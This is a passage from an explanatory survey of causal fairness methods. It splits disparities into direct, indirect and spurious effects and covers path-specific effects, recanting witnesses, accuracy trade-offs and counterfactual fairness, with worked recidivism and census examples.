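The reverse transition now makes a difference. Among white defendants, treating them as Black raises the rate by 7.4 points. Changing only their convictions raises it by 8 points. Doing both raises it by 17.4 points, 2 more than the sum. Those 2 points appear only when race and convictions change together, and the explanation formula includes them in the indirect effect, making it 10 points.

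Zhang and Bareinboim also give a mirror image of the formula, which looks at what would happen to Black defendants if race took the value x0. It is just as valid, and it divides the same gap differently:

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction, either version | 5.0 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 17.8 |
| Interaction, group x0 treated as x1 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 22.4 |
| Interaction, group x1 treated as x0 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 22.4 |

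Both direct effects are correct, because there are two ways to stop this tool from using race. Treating everybody as Black reduces the gap by 7.4 points, to 15, while treating everybody as white reduces it by 9.6 points, to 12.8. An analyst who reports a single "direct share" for a tool with interactions should therefore say which of the two effects it comes from.

Splitting a small disparity into its sources can also reveal larger effects that cancel out. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the disparity was below 1 percentage point, although the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 points in opposite directions. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* finds a milder case in real data. It applies the formula to a 2023 American health survey and compares the rate of diabetes among Black and Hispanic respondents with the rate among white respondents.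 The direct effect is 5.7 points, and another 2.7 points run through education, income, body mass and exercise. However, the minority respondents are younger, which takes away 5.2 points and leaves a gap of only about 3. A developer who trains a classifier until the disparity is zero may only have made the effects cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that removing the disparity in training is almost never enough to make the separate effects what they should be.

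### What the standard fairness model assumes

The first and last rows of the worked example are rates that anyone could count in the county's records. The two middle rows describe things that never happened, so the analyst needs assumptions to fill them in. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model, with its blocks of confounders and mediators, supplies enough of them to make all three effects identifiable. A single formula then covers every row:

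```
P(ŷ(a, W(b)) | c) = Σ P(ŷ | a, z, w) × P(w | b, z) × P(z | c)
                   z,w
```

Here a is the race that acts on the score directly, b is the race that shapes the convictions, and c is the group that supplies the ages. Setting all three to x0 gives the first row of the table. Switching a, then b, then c to x1 gives the other rows in turn. Subtracting one row from the next produces an estimation formula for each effect, for example

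```
DE(x0→x1) = Σ [ P(ŷ | x1, z, w) − P(ŷ | x0, z, w) ] × P(w | x0, z) × P(z | x0)
           z,w
```

Every factor on the right is an ordinary frequency. The analyst compares the scores of Black and white defendants with the same age and record, then averages the differences, weighting each combination of age and record by how common it is among white defendants.

Each factor depends on an assumption:

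- Race must not affect the confounders. Otherwise the ages in P(z | c) would have to change whenever race does.
- Among people with the same confounders, no hidden factor may link race to convictions. Only then do the records of young Black defendants show what young white defendants' records would have been.
- No hidden factor may link race or convictions to the prediction once the analyst has taken the confounders into account. This holds automatically for a program whose inputs are all in the graph, since nothing else can influence its output. It can easily fail for a judge, or for a program with inputs that the auditor cannot see.
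- The groups must overlap. If no white defendant is young with several convictions, the data contain no score for such a person.

The model treats all the mediators as one block, so it gives a single indirect effect for all of them. Zhang and Bareinboim point out that the model fits any data on the four blocks of variables, because it implies no independence between them. It is therefore widely applicable, but no pattern in those variables can show that it is wrong. Researchers have to justify it from knowledge of how the county, the bank or the university works.

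There are usually too many variables to tabulate, so analysts estimate the factors with machine-learning models. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a package for this, faircause, in the statistical language R. The definitions also assume there are distinct groups to compare. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a continuous attribute, such as age, would allow infinitely many comparisons.

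The split between direct, indirect and spurious effects depends heavily on which variables the analyst treats as confounders and which as mediators. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* introduces FairMind, software that calculates the split and has a language model write up the result, and tests it on the gap between men and women in American census income data. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, women were about 19 percentage points more likely to have a low income, and about 16 of those points were direct. A second analysis used native country and "relationship" as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators. In that analysis, 97 percent of a 17-point gap was spurious, nearly all of it because of relationship, and the paper concludes that there was no substantial discrimination.

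That conclusion is hard to accept because whether someone is a "husband" depends on their sex, and the protected attribute must not affect a confounder. There is also hardly any overlap between the sexes on this variable, because women are not husbands. Treating relationship as a mediator would probably move most of the gap from the spurious effect to the causal ones. The software computes the formula correctly either way, but it cannot determine whether relationship is a confounder or a mediator.

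### What counts as direct

As with schooling in the COMPAS graph, "direct" only means "not through any measured mediator". In the worked example, if the analyst has no conviction records, the formula has no indirect path and the direct effect is 40.6 − 27.6 = 13 points instead of 5, although the tool and its predictions are the same.

A direct effect does not show that a decision-maker used race unless the graph includes every other route from race to the decision. An auditor can check this for a program with a known list of inputs, but usually not for a human institution.

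Ai (2026), in *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes*, shows how much can end up in the direct effect. The study uses a national survey that followed American students from the ninth grade, and it compares the grades of students with and without attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in science and mathematics. Among 14,600 students, those with a diagnosis had grades 0.670 standard deviations lower. The split was as follows:

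| Part of the gap | Standard deviations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.424 | 63% |
| Indirect, through mathematics courses and science clubs | −0.102 | 15% |
| Spurious, through sex, race, family background and earlier attitudes | −0.144 | 22% |

Ai suggests that the direct part may reflect stigma or the way schools respond to the diagnosis, and that it may also include the effects of mediators the survey did not measure. The unmeasured mediators deserve a lot of weight, because the only measured ones are three mathematics courses and science club membership. Trouble concentrating in class or finishing homework is part of ADHD itself and would lower grades even in a school that treated every student alike, but its effect counts as direct here.

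Ai also found that a hidden confounder would have to explain about 14 percent of the remaining variation in both the diagnosis and the grades to cancel the estimated effect of ADHD on grades. Sex, the recorded confounder most closely tied to the diagnosis, explains less than 2 percent of the variation in diagnoses. The estimates also hardly moved when Ai dropped students whose characteristics made a diagnosis extremely likely or unlikely. These are good reasons to believe that ADHD lowers grades, but they have no bearing on the missing mediators. Leaving out a mediator moves part of a real effect from the indirect column to the direct one without creating a false effect.

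### The accuracy cost of removing each effect

An organisation that wants to remove a causal effect from its predictions will want to know how much accuracy it would lose. The loss can matter in court, because some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted it as part of the business need that justifies a practice with a disparate impact. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) calculate how much of the loss comes from removing each causal effect.

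They first define the best predictor for a given set of effects to remove as the one that minimises prediction error under two conditions. The effects in the set must be zero, and every other effect must be as large as it is for the actual outcome. The second condition prevents the predictor from compensating for a forbidden path by increasing the effect along a permitted one. To find this predictor, they train a neural network with a penalty for breaking the conditions, and increase the penalty until the network passes a statistical test on data it has not seen.

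There are eight such predictors, one for each combination of the three effects. Plečko and Bareinboim measure how much removing an effect increases error by comparing the predictor that keeps it with the one that removes it. Since the increase can depend on which effects are already gone, they average it over all six orders of removal, which gives each effect its Shapley value. They do the same for the fall in the disparity. They then divide the fall in the disparity by the increase in error to get the causal fairness/utility ratio, the amount of disparity removed per unit of added error.

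In the worked example, suppose the original formula, without the interaction, gives each defendant's true risk, the two groups are equal in size, and the developer considers only predictors that add up weighted inputs. Removing the direct effect means dropping the weight on race. Removing the indirect effect means dropping the weight on convictions and raising the weight on youth from 0.2 to 0.24 to keep the spurious effect the same. To remove the spurious effect, the developer has to give youth a weight of −0.04, which offsets the extra convictions of young defendants. The errors in the table are mean squared differences from the true risk.

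| Effect removed | Gap removed | Added error if removed alone | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.0 points | 0.0006 | 0.0022 |
| Indirect | 8.0 points | 0.0357 | 0.0376 |
| Spurious | 4.8 points | 0.0144 | 0.0160 |
| All three | 17.8 points | 0.0558 | 0.0558 |

The accuracy losses from removing each effect separately add up to 0.0507, less than the loss from removing them all together, so the averaging is necessary. The direct effect produces 28 percent of the gap, but removing it accounts for only 4 percent of the lost accuracy. Removing the indirect effect greatly reduces accuracy because the predictor has to ignore convictions altogether. About 96 percent of the accuracy lost by removing this effect alone comes from ignoring differences in convictions between defendants of the same race and age, which have nothing to do with the gap between the groups.

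Plečko and Bareinboim found a similar pattern in census data on the salaries of American government employees. Removing the indirect effect of sex caused the largest loss of accuracy. This effect runs partly through education, family status and type of work, which are strong predictors of anyone's salary. Removing the direct effect reduced accuracy less and still narrowed the gap considerably, so it had the best ratio of gap reduction to accuracy loss.

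For the Broward County data, they trained their own models to predict reoffending and measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not. Removing the indirect effect of race lowered AUROC by about 12 percent and reduced the disparity by 5 points. Removing the spurious effect lowered AUROC by about 6 percent and reduced the disparity by 3 points, so slightly less AUROC was lost per point of disparity removed. Removing the direct effect lowered AUROC by almost nothing. In a dataset on credit card defaults, only the indirect effect of sex mattered, and removing it lowered AUROC by 5 percent and reduced the disparity by 1.5 points.

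Plečko and Bareinboim conclude from these results that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension when fairness means removing causal effects. Other researchers have found little or no tension, but Plečko and Bareinboim point out that those studies often use criteria such as equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies automatically. Such a predictor also reproduces every effect of race on the outcome.

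All these losses in accuracy are relative to the recorded outcome. Part of the indirect effect in Broward County may reflect policing, and a model that drops that part will predict arrests less accurately. It might predict actual offending as well or better, but we can't tell from arrest records.

### Adjusting the mediators

A developer can also adjust a mediator instead of ignoring it. One method, fairadapt, does this while keeping each person's rank within their group. A Black defendant with more convictions than 80 percent of Black defendants of the same age is assigned the number of convictions that would exceed those of 80 percent of white defendants of that age. This gives the groups similar records but preserves the differences between people within each group.

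*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) uses this method to control the output of language models. In its main example, an analyst testing an employment service wants stories about fictional job applicants that do not reproduce the effect of sex on salary. The system learns from census data how education, employment and salary depend on sex and age, and removes the effects the analyst selects. It then draws values for each applicant from the adjusted population and tells the language model to write a story that contains them.

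The tests used four language models on three national surveys and one synthetic population. A separate model extracted the values from the stories so that the effects could be computed again. When all three effects were removed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 comparisons. Because the language model only writes up values that the system has already chosen, the test mainly shows that the writing does not bring the gap back. The system needs representative data about the population and a credible causal graph.

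The analyst in the example wants to remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep the effect through education. A single indirect effect doesn't isolate the effect through education, because employment is also a mediator and sex may influence it independently of education.

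## Path-specific effects: tracing a disparity through named attributes

A court might accept that a risk score depends on adult convictions but object to its use of juvenile records. A single indirect effect combines the influence of race through both. To separate them, an analyst needs path-specific effects, which measure how much the prediction changes when race changes only along chosen paths.

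### Two mediators and four paths

Let J be 1 for defendants with a juvenile record and W be 1 for those with adult convictions. Race affects both, and a juvenile record makes adult convictions more likely, perhaps because it makes work harder to find. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out age and other confounders:

```
P(J = 1) = 0.1 + 0.2x
P(W = 1) = 0.2 + 0.15x + 0.3j
P(Ŷ = 1) = 0.1 + 0.05x + 0.2j + 0.4w
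```

In group x0, 21.2 percent of defendants get a high score, compared with 38.6 percent in group x1, a disparity of 17.4 points. Four paths lead from race to the score: X → Ŷ, X → J → Ŷ, X → W → Ŷ and X → J → W → Ŷ.

To isolate X → W → Ŷ, the analyst sets race to x1 on the arrow from X to W and to x0 on the other two arrows out of X. This gives the nested counterfactual ŷ(x0, J(x0), W(x1, J(x0))). It describes white defendants who acquire adult convictions as Black men would, but who had a white childhood and whom the tool treats as white. If no hidden factor connects the variables, ordinary frequencies give the rate of high scores in this scenario:

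```
Σ P(ŷ | x0, j, w) × P(w | x1, j) × P(j | x0)
j,w
```

Juvenile records stay at 10 percent, adult convictions rise from 23 to 38 percent, and high scores rise to 27.2 percent. The effect along this path is therefore 6 points. The table gives the other effects, calculated the same way.

| Race set to x1 along | Juvenile record | Adult convictions | High score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no path | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.212 | |
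| X → Ŷ | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.262 | 0.050 |
| X → W → Ŷ | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.272 | 0.060 |
| both paths through J | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.276 | 0.064 |

The last row combines two paths, because in general no amount of data can separate them.

### The recanting witness

To isolate X → J → Ŷ, the analyst has to give the tool the juvenile record that a white man would have had if he were Black, J(x1), but adult convictions that follow from the record he would have had as a white man, J(x0). J therefore has to take two values at once for the same man. The effect depends on how often each pair of values of J(x0) and J(x1) occurs in the same person, and no dataset contains this information. Researchers call J a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their testimony.

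The smallest graph with this problem has four variables. Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, draw it in this shape:

```
X → J → Ŷ
    J → W → Ŷ
```

Suppose 20 percent of white defendants and 40 percent of Black defendants have a juvenile record, everyone with a juvenile record goes on to have adult convictions, nobody else does, and the tool flags anyone with either. The tool flags 20 percent of white defendants. If race changes only along X → J → Ŷ, their adult convictions stay the same, and the tool flags every white defendant who would have a juvenile record either as white or as Black. If everyone who would have a record as white would also have one as Black, the tool flags 40 percent, and the effect is 20 points. If nobody would have a record in both cases, it flags 60 percent, and the effect is 40 points. Both scenarios have the same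 causal graph and produce identical records. An analyst can get 20 points by assuming that anyone who would have a juvenile record as white would also have one as Black, but the data cannot confirm that assumption.

*A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) gives the general rule, which comes from earlier work by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. A variable is a recanting witness if it lies on one of the chosen paths and can also affect the prediction through a route that belongs to none of them. If there are no hidden common causes, a path-specific effect is identifiable exactly when there is no recanting witness. The direct effect always meets this condition. In the first example, the analyst can measure the combined effect of the two paths through J but needs a further assumption to separate them. The additive formula for Ŷ is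 such an assumption, and it splits the 6.4 points into 4 and 2.4.

Researchers disagree about what to do when an effect is not identifiable. Zhang and colleagues' 2017 method deletes arrows into the decision until the witness disappears. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, object that this amounts to "redefining success", because a repair that works in an altered graph may not work in the real world. They suggest measuring the missing variables, calculating bounds, or constraining a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identifiable. The last option is safe only if the effects along all those paths have the same sign, because opposite effects can cancel. In their later article, Zhang and colleagues calculate bounds, like the 20 and 40 points above.

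### Fair and unfair paths

Path-specific fairness requires the analyst to label each path fair or unfair, and the unfair paths must carry no effect. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of an agency that hires construction workers. Sex is allowed to affect hiring through a strength test, but not directly or through the number of children an applicant has. For an accountant's job, the path through the strength test would be unfair too. The analyst must judge which paths are fair, because the data cannot determine this. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) applies the requirement to each person's actual group and notes that it can become counterfactual fairness if every path counts as unfair.

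Labeling paths as fair or unfair also affects which statistical criteria make sense. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, argue that demographic parity is appropriate when all paths from race to the outcome are unfair. Equalized odds can be appropriate when all the paths are fair, but not when even one is unfair, because a perfect predictor would still pass.

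### Unresolved and proxy discrimination

A graph with ten mediators can have 1,024 causal paths, so labelling them all is tedious. Kilbertus and colleagues label attributes instead and define two kinds of discrimination:

- A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if some causal path leads to it from the protected attribute without passing through a resolving variable, one whose dependence on the protected attribute people accept.
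- A predictor shows proxy discrimination if intervening on a designated proxy changes the distribution of predictions. To avoid it with neighbourhood N as the proxy, P(ŷ | do(N = n)) must be the same for every n.

The two definitions treat unlabelled attributes differently. Suppose race influences convictions, neighbourhood and employment, and the auditor labels convictions as resolving and neighbourhood as a proxy. Employment has no label, and neighbourhood does not affect it. A tool that uses only employment shows unresolved discrimination, because race reaches the prediction without passing through convictions. It shows no proxy discrimination, because moving people to another neighbourhood would not change their scores. Kilbertus and colleagues describe unresolved discrimination as the sceptic's view, in which a path is suspect until someone justifies it, and proxy discrimination as the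 benevolent view, in which a path is acceptable until someone objects.

Removing proxy discrimination may require using the proxy. Let convictions depend on race and on how heavily police patrol the neighbourhood:

```
W = αx + βn + noise
```

A score of the form λ(W − βN) subtracts the convictions that the patrols added, so neighbourhood no longer has any overall influence on the score. Leaving out N would keep its influence through W. The analyst needs β to be the causal effect of neighbourhood on convictions. Regressing convictions on neighbourhood alone would give a biased estimate, because race affects both.

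Unresolved discrimination has a similar remedy, but it requires the protected attribute as an input. Without it, the developer may have to drop a mixed attribute and lose the acceptable part of its influence. A legal ban on using race could therefore hinder this remedy. Zhang and colleagues also point out that Kilbertus and colleagues' criteria detect discrimination but don't measure its size, and that their repair procedures assume linear equations.

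### Three ways to remove an unfair effect

Three methods try to remove the effect along unfair paths while keeping the rest. All three were tested on American census data, with income as the outcome. In each test, the direct path from sex to income and the paths through marital status were treated as unfair. The accuracies in the table are only roughly comparable because the data preparation differed between tests.

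| Method | What it changes | Use of a new person's mediators | Accuracy after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | decisions in the training data | as recorded | about 80.5% |
| Nabi and Shpitser | the fitted model | replaced by averages | 72%, from 82% |
| Chiappa and Gillam | the person's mediators | corrected individually | about 80%, from 83% |

Zhang and colleagues first measure the effect along the direct path and the effect along all paths through attributes that the analyst considers unjustified, such as postcode in a loan decision. If either effect exceeds a threshold (5 percentage points in their tests), they adjust the probability of each decision given its inputs. They choose the adjustment that brings both effects below the threshold while changing the joint distribution as little as possible, measured by squared distance. They then generate new data from the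 adjusted distribution and train an ordinary classifier on it.

In the American census income data, Zhang and colleagues found a direct effect of sex of 2.5 points and an effect of 17.5 points through marital status. FairMind's first analysis of such data left out marital status and counted most of the gap as direct. In Dutch census data on occupation, the direct effect was 22 points and the effect through marital status was 0.1 points. Classifiers trained on the repaired American data had a direct effect of 2.3 points and an effect of about 4 points through marital status. Zhang and colleagues compared this repair with an older method that alters the other attributes until they no longer reveal sex. The older method also repaired the training data, but classifiers trained on its output had an effect of about 17 points through marital status.

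Nabi and Shpitser object that this repair does not change new cases, so a classifier trained on fair data will judge people from an unfair world. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues alter only the decisions and leave the distribution of applicants' other attributes unchanged.

Nabi and Shpitser instead fit a model of the whole process by maximum likelihood, under the constraint that the unfair effect stays within chosen limits. They describe the result as the "fair world" closest to the real one. If the constraint changes the model of the mediators, a new person's recorded mediators come from the real world rather than the fair one, so the method averages over the values the mediators could take in the fair world. Applied to the risk score in this way, it would give the same prediction to all defendants of the same race, age and sex, whatever their records.

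On the census data, the unfair effect was an odds ratio of 3.16, meaning that a woman's odds of a high income would be about three times as high if her sex and marital status were those she would have as a man. Constraining the ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82 to 72 percent. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, report 74 percent accuracy for one of their own models and describe this as the level of a dummy classifier, so the constrained model had lost almost all its predictive value.

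Chiappa and Gillam keep the individual information by correcting each person's mediators. A linear version of the juvenile-record example shows how, with J and W now counting offences:

```
J = 1 + x + u_J
W = 1 + x + 0.5J + u_W
score = 1 + 0.5J + 0.5W
```

Suppose a Black defendant (x = 1) has three juvenile offences and five adult convictions, and the analyst considers only the arrow from race to juvenile offences unfair. The equations give him background factors of u_J = 1 and u_W = 1.5. Setting race to 0 on the unfair arrow reduces his juvenile offences to 2 and therefore his adult convictions to 4.5. His score falls from 5 to 4.25. The corrected record still reflects that he offended more than average for his group, information that Nabi and Shpitser's averaging would discard.

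For non-linear data, Chiappa and Gillam estimate the background factors with neural networks. If the model of a mediator is wrong, the estimated background factor can absorb part of the effect of sex and carry it into the "fair" prediction. They therefore penalise any dependence between these factors and sex. This worked at first on the census data, but with prolonged training accuracy fell to that of a dummy classifier.

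Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, identify a further difference. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint applies only to the average effect, so a model can satisfy it by favouring some women and harming others. Chiappa and Gillam aim for fairness to each individual, but this depends on background factors that simply add to a variable's value. Chikahara and colleagues try to avoid both problems by limiting the probability that changing sex along the unfair paths would change a person's prediction. Data cannot reveal this probability, but it is at most

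```
2 × [ p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) ]
```

where p and q are the rates of positive predictions before and after the change. They train the classifier to make this bound small and report only a slight loss of accuracy. The bound is very loose, however. If p and q are both 30 percent, it is 84 percent, even if no individual's prediction would change. It reaches zero only when the classifier gives everyone the same prediction, so a classifier that makes useful distinctions can't use it to prove that it is fair to individuals.

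Later work has kept Nabi and Shpitser's definition of fairness while seeking better ways to train the predictor. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) addresses limitations of their procedure, and *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) minimises the predictor's expected error subject to constraints on path-specific effects.

### The recidivism experiment

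Nabi and Shpitser also applied their method to ProPublica's data on Black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained a model to predict reoffending within two years, treating the path from race through prior convictions as fair and the direct path as unfair. The model was a sum of many small decision trees. They fitted it by repeated random sampling and imposed the constraint by rejecting samples that violated it.

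| Model | Direct effect of race (odds ratio) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.3 | 67.8% |
| Direct effect constrained | 0.95 to 1.05 | 66.4% |
| Race removed from the inputs | not reported | 64.0% |

An odds ratio of 1.3 would raise a 50 percent predicted risk to about 57 percent. Removing the effect lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while deleting race lowered it by 3.8. Nabi and Shpitser attribute the difference to the information race carries. They give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

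In a linear regression, as they point out, constraining the direct effect to exactly zero is the same as dropping race. But a model built from trees can still use race to raise some defendants' predictions and lower others', provided the average effect stays near 1. Some of the constrained model's extra accuracy could therefore also come from the unequal treatment of individuals that Chikahara and colleagues warn about.

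Nabi and Shpitser could not run Northpointe's COMPAS tool, so they trained a model that used convictions and demographic information other than race to predict whether a defendant's COMPAS score was high or low. They estimated a direct effect of 2.1 and concluded that Northpointe's model is "severely discriminatory".

The figure of 2.1 is better evidence of a racial difference among defendants with similar recorded histories than of a direct use of race. The approximation has no race input, so the direct effect of race in it must be 1, meaning no effect. The 2.1 comes from a larger statistical model, which requires the approximation to be right only on average over the races and lets the prediction for a given record vary with race. That variation could come from the unpublished questionnaire answers.

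### FACTS: dividing the whole disparity among paths

Path-specific effects follow only causal paths, so they leave out the part of a disparity that comes from confounders. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, present FACTS, an algorithm that also includes non-causal paths. It considers every "active" path between race and the prediction, meaning every path without a collider, a variable at which two arrows on the path meet head to head. X ← Z → Ŷ is active although race does not cause Z. X → W ← Z → Ŷ is not, because the arrows meet at W and no association passes through. The algorithm works as follows:

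1. Start from a causal graph, which an expert can supply or a program can learn from the data. Some of its edges may have no known direction.
2. Search outwards from race, one edge at a time, and keep every path that could be active. If part of a path cannot be active, neither can the whole, so the search can abandon it early.
3. Where the unknown directions make the order of two neighbouring attributes ambiguous, merge the attributes into a group and treat the group as one variable.
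4. Fit a regression that predicts each attribute from the ones before it, and keep each person's error term, which plays the role of a background factor.
5. For a set of paths T, recompute each person's prediction, using their real race along the paths in T and a randomly drawn race along all the others.
6. Calculate each path's Shapley value from these predictions, and subtract its average in one group from its average in the other. The difference is the path's contribution to the disparity.

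The procedure returns the original predictions when T contains every path, and predictions that no longer depend on race when T is empty. The contributions therefore add up to the whole disparity, apart from estimation error.

Step 5 often requires an attribute to take two values at once, one for computing the prediction and another for computing a later attribute. FACTS gets both from the fitted regressions, so it always produces a number, even for a path with a recanting witness. That number depends on the regressions, because the records alone are consistent with other numbers. A contribution along a non-causal path is spurious, so it does not show what would happen if someone's race changed.

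Pan and colleagues compared FACTS with ordinary path-specific effects on simulated data with known path contributions, using a neural network and XGBoost, which combines decision trees. FACTS had smaller errors in three of the four comparisons and an equal error in the fourth. The largest difference was for XGBoost on non-linear data, where the normalised error was 0.10 for FACTS and 0.20 for path-specific effects. On the Broward County data, the sum of the path-specific effects differed from the disparity by 59 to 66 percent, compared with 6 to 15 percent for the FACTS contributions.

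The Broward County models were Pan and colleagues' own. They predicted whether 6,172 defendants would avoid reoffending for two years, and race was not an input. These were the main contributions to white defendants' higher rate of favourable predictions:

| Path | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| race – age → prediction | 10.9 |
| race → prior crimes → prediction | 6.6 |
| race → juvenile record → prior crimes → prediction | 1.7 |
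| race – age → juvenile record → prior crimes → prediction | 0.5 |
| race – age → juvenile record → prediction | 0.5 |
| race – age → prior crimes → prediction | −1.7 |

Their graph, learned partly from the data, gives no direction to the edge between race and age. Since race doesn't cause age, the largest contribution, which runs through age, should be counted as spurious. The table also separates two paths through prior crimes, one of which passes through the juvenile record. Attributing the disparity to features would combine them.

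FACTS can also build a fairer model by keeping only some of the paths. It scores each path by its contribution to accuracy and to the disparity, then drops paths to balance the two. In a health survey used to predict 15-year survival, the path through poverty and food assistance contributed the most to the racial gap, 3.2 points. At one setting, the algorithm kept this path and one through blood cell counts that contributed −0.8 points, partly because the second offset some of the first. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that keeping two opposing effects to reduce the total is odd, and attribute this to measuring fairness with a single disparity figure.

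### Ranking the sources

A government with a limited budget may want to know which source of discrimination to tackle first. Ravishankar, Malviya and Ravindran (2021), in *A Causal Approach for Unfair Edge Prioritization and Discrimination Removal*, rank single arrows in the causal graph instead of whole paths. In their example, race influences a judge's bail decision both directly and through literacy and employment. If the arrow from race to literacy is the main problem, scholarships might help more than changing the bail decision.

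"A Causal Approach for Unfair Edge Prioritization and Discrimination Removal" gives each arrow out of a protected attribute two scores. The first, edge unfairness, uses the edge flow, which is the direct effect along the arrow converted into a positive quantity. The score measures how much the probabilities of the variable at the arrow's head change, per unit of flow, when the flow is set to zero. The second score measures how much the total unfairness in the decision could fall if the arrow became less unfair. No general formula expresses the total in terms of the arrows, so the paper derives an upper bound for it and calculates how fast the bound falls. The paper also proves that the total is zero if every arrow's unfairness is zero.

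The ranking is less certain for partial improvements, because quickly reducing an upper bound on unfairness may not quickly reduce the unfairness itself. The method also requires a complete causal graph with no unobserved variables.

In *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, Blau, Fariha and colleagues (2025) look for the factors behind a disparity and the subgroups in which it is most pronounced or reversed. Their system, ExDis, explains differences in a recorded outcome, which need not come from a classifier. It first finds subgroups that are large enough to matter, then searches within each for a factor whose causal effect on the outcome differs between the two groups being compared. Finally, it selects a small set of subgroups with strong explanations and little overlap.

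One ExDis example comes from a survey of technology workers, in which data and business analysts earned about $106,000 on average and back-end developers about $96,000. Among white respondents aged 25 to 34, who made up 35 percent of the sample, six to eight years of professional coding experience raised an analyst's pay by $44,000 but a developer's by only $10,000. ExDis would report this subgroup together with coding experience.

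ExDis treats a factor as a source if it affects the two groups differently, whereas a path-specific effect can arise when a factor affects both groups equally but one group has more of it. In the example with two mediators, adult convictions add 40 points to anyone's chance of a high score. The path from race through these convictions accounts for 6 points of the disparity, but ExDis would not report them because their effect is the same for both groups.

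## Counterfactual fairness and what it says about sources

The effects measured so far are averages over a group of defendants. Counterfactual fairness applies the comparison to each person: a prediction must be the same as it would have been if the person's protected attribute had been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed it as a standard for designing predictors. In the notation used here, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

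```
P(Ŷ(x) = y | X = x, Z = z, W = w) = P(Ŷ(x′) = y | X = x, Z = z, W = w)
```

for every record (x, z, w), every prediction y, and every value x′ that the attribute can take. Both sides concern the same people, those with a given record. The left side is the prediction they actually receive, and the right side is the one they would have received with the attribute set to x′.

### One defendant in three steps

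Suppose race (x = 1 for Black defendants), youth (z = 1 for young defendants) and a background factor u determine the number of prior convictions, and a tool turns convictions and youth into a score:

```
W     = 1 + 2x + z + u
score = 1 + 0.5W + z
```

A young Black defendant has five convictions and a score of 4.5. To find the score he would have received as a white man, the analyst takes three steps:

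1. Infer the background factor from his record. Since 5 = 1 + 2 + 1 + u, his u is 1, meaning one conviction more than the model expects for a young Black man.
2. Set x to 0 and leave z and u alone.
3. Recompute everything that depends on x. His convictions become 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3, and his score becomes 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.5.

The score falls by a point, so the tool is not counterfactually fair. Researchers call the three steps abduction, action and prediction. Here the record determines u exactly, but often it doesn't. If the record showed only whether he had any convictions, many values of u would fit, and abduction would give each a probability. The definition therefore compares probabilities, not single predictions.

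### Why flipping the race entry is a different test

Flipping the race entry while everything else stays fixed would have cleared this tool, because race is not one of its inputs. Now consider a corrected tool that subtracts the convictions that the model attributes to race:

```
score = 1 + 0.5(W − 2x) + z
```

The corrected tool gives the defendant 3.5, and it would also give him 3.5 as a white man with three convictions, so it is counterfactually fair. But it fails the flip test, because changing his race entry to white while keeping his five convictions raises the score to 4.5. The tool that passes the flip test transmits the effect of race, which the corrected tool removes.

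Unlike the flip test, the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues holds constant only what does not causally depend on the protected attribute. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, give the example of a man applying for a loan, whose female counterpart would probably have a different income. The two tests are easy to confuse. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists an "Unfairness Score" among the variants of counterfactual fairness. This score is the share of people whose predicted label would change if their demographic information changed and all other factors stayed fixed, which, taken literally, is the flip test.

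Ceragioli and Primiero avoid modeling the counterpart's income. They run the classifier on only those features that the protected attribute does not affect, and compare the result with the original prediction. This requires less causal knowledge, but the two predictions rest on different amounts of information, so they could differ simply because the income entry is missing.

### Building a counterfactually fair predictor

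Any predictor that uses only variables the protected attribute does not affect is counterfactually fair, since none of its inputs would change. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to find such variables, each of which needs stronger assumptions than the one before:

- Use only recorded variables that the attribute does not affect. There are often few of these, or none.
- Assume a hidden cause, such as a student's knowledge, and infer it from the record.
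- Assume that each recorded variable is a function of its causes plus an error term, and use the error terms as inputs. The u in the example above is one.

They tried the last two on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error (root mean square) | Counterfactually fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | race, sex, grades, exam score | 0.873 | no |
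| Unaware | grades, exam score | 0.894 | no |
| Fair K | inferred knowledge | 0.929 | if the model is right |
| Fair Add | error terms | 0.918 | if the model is right |

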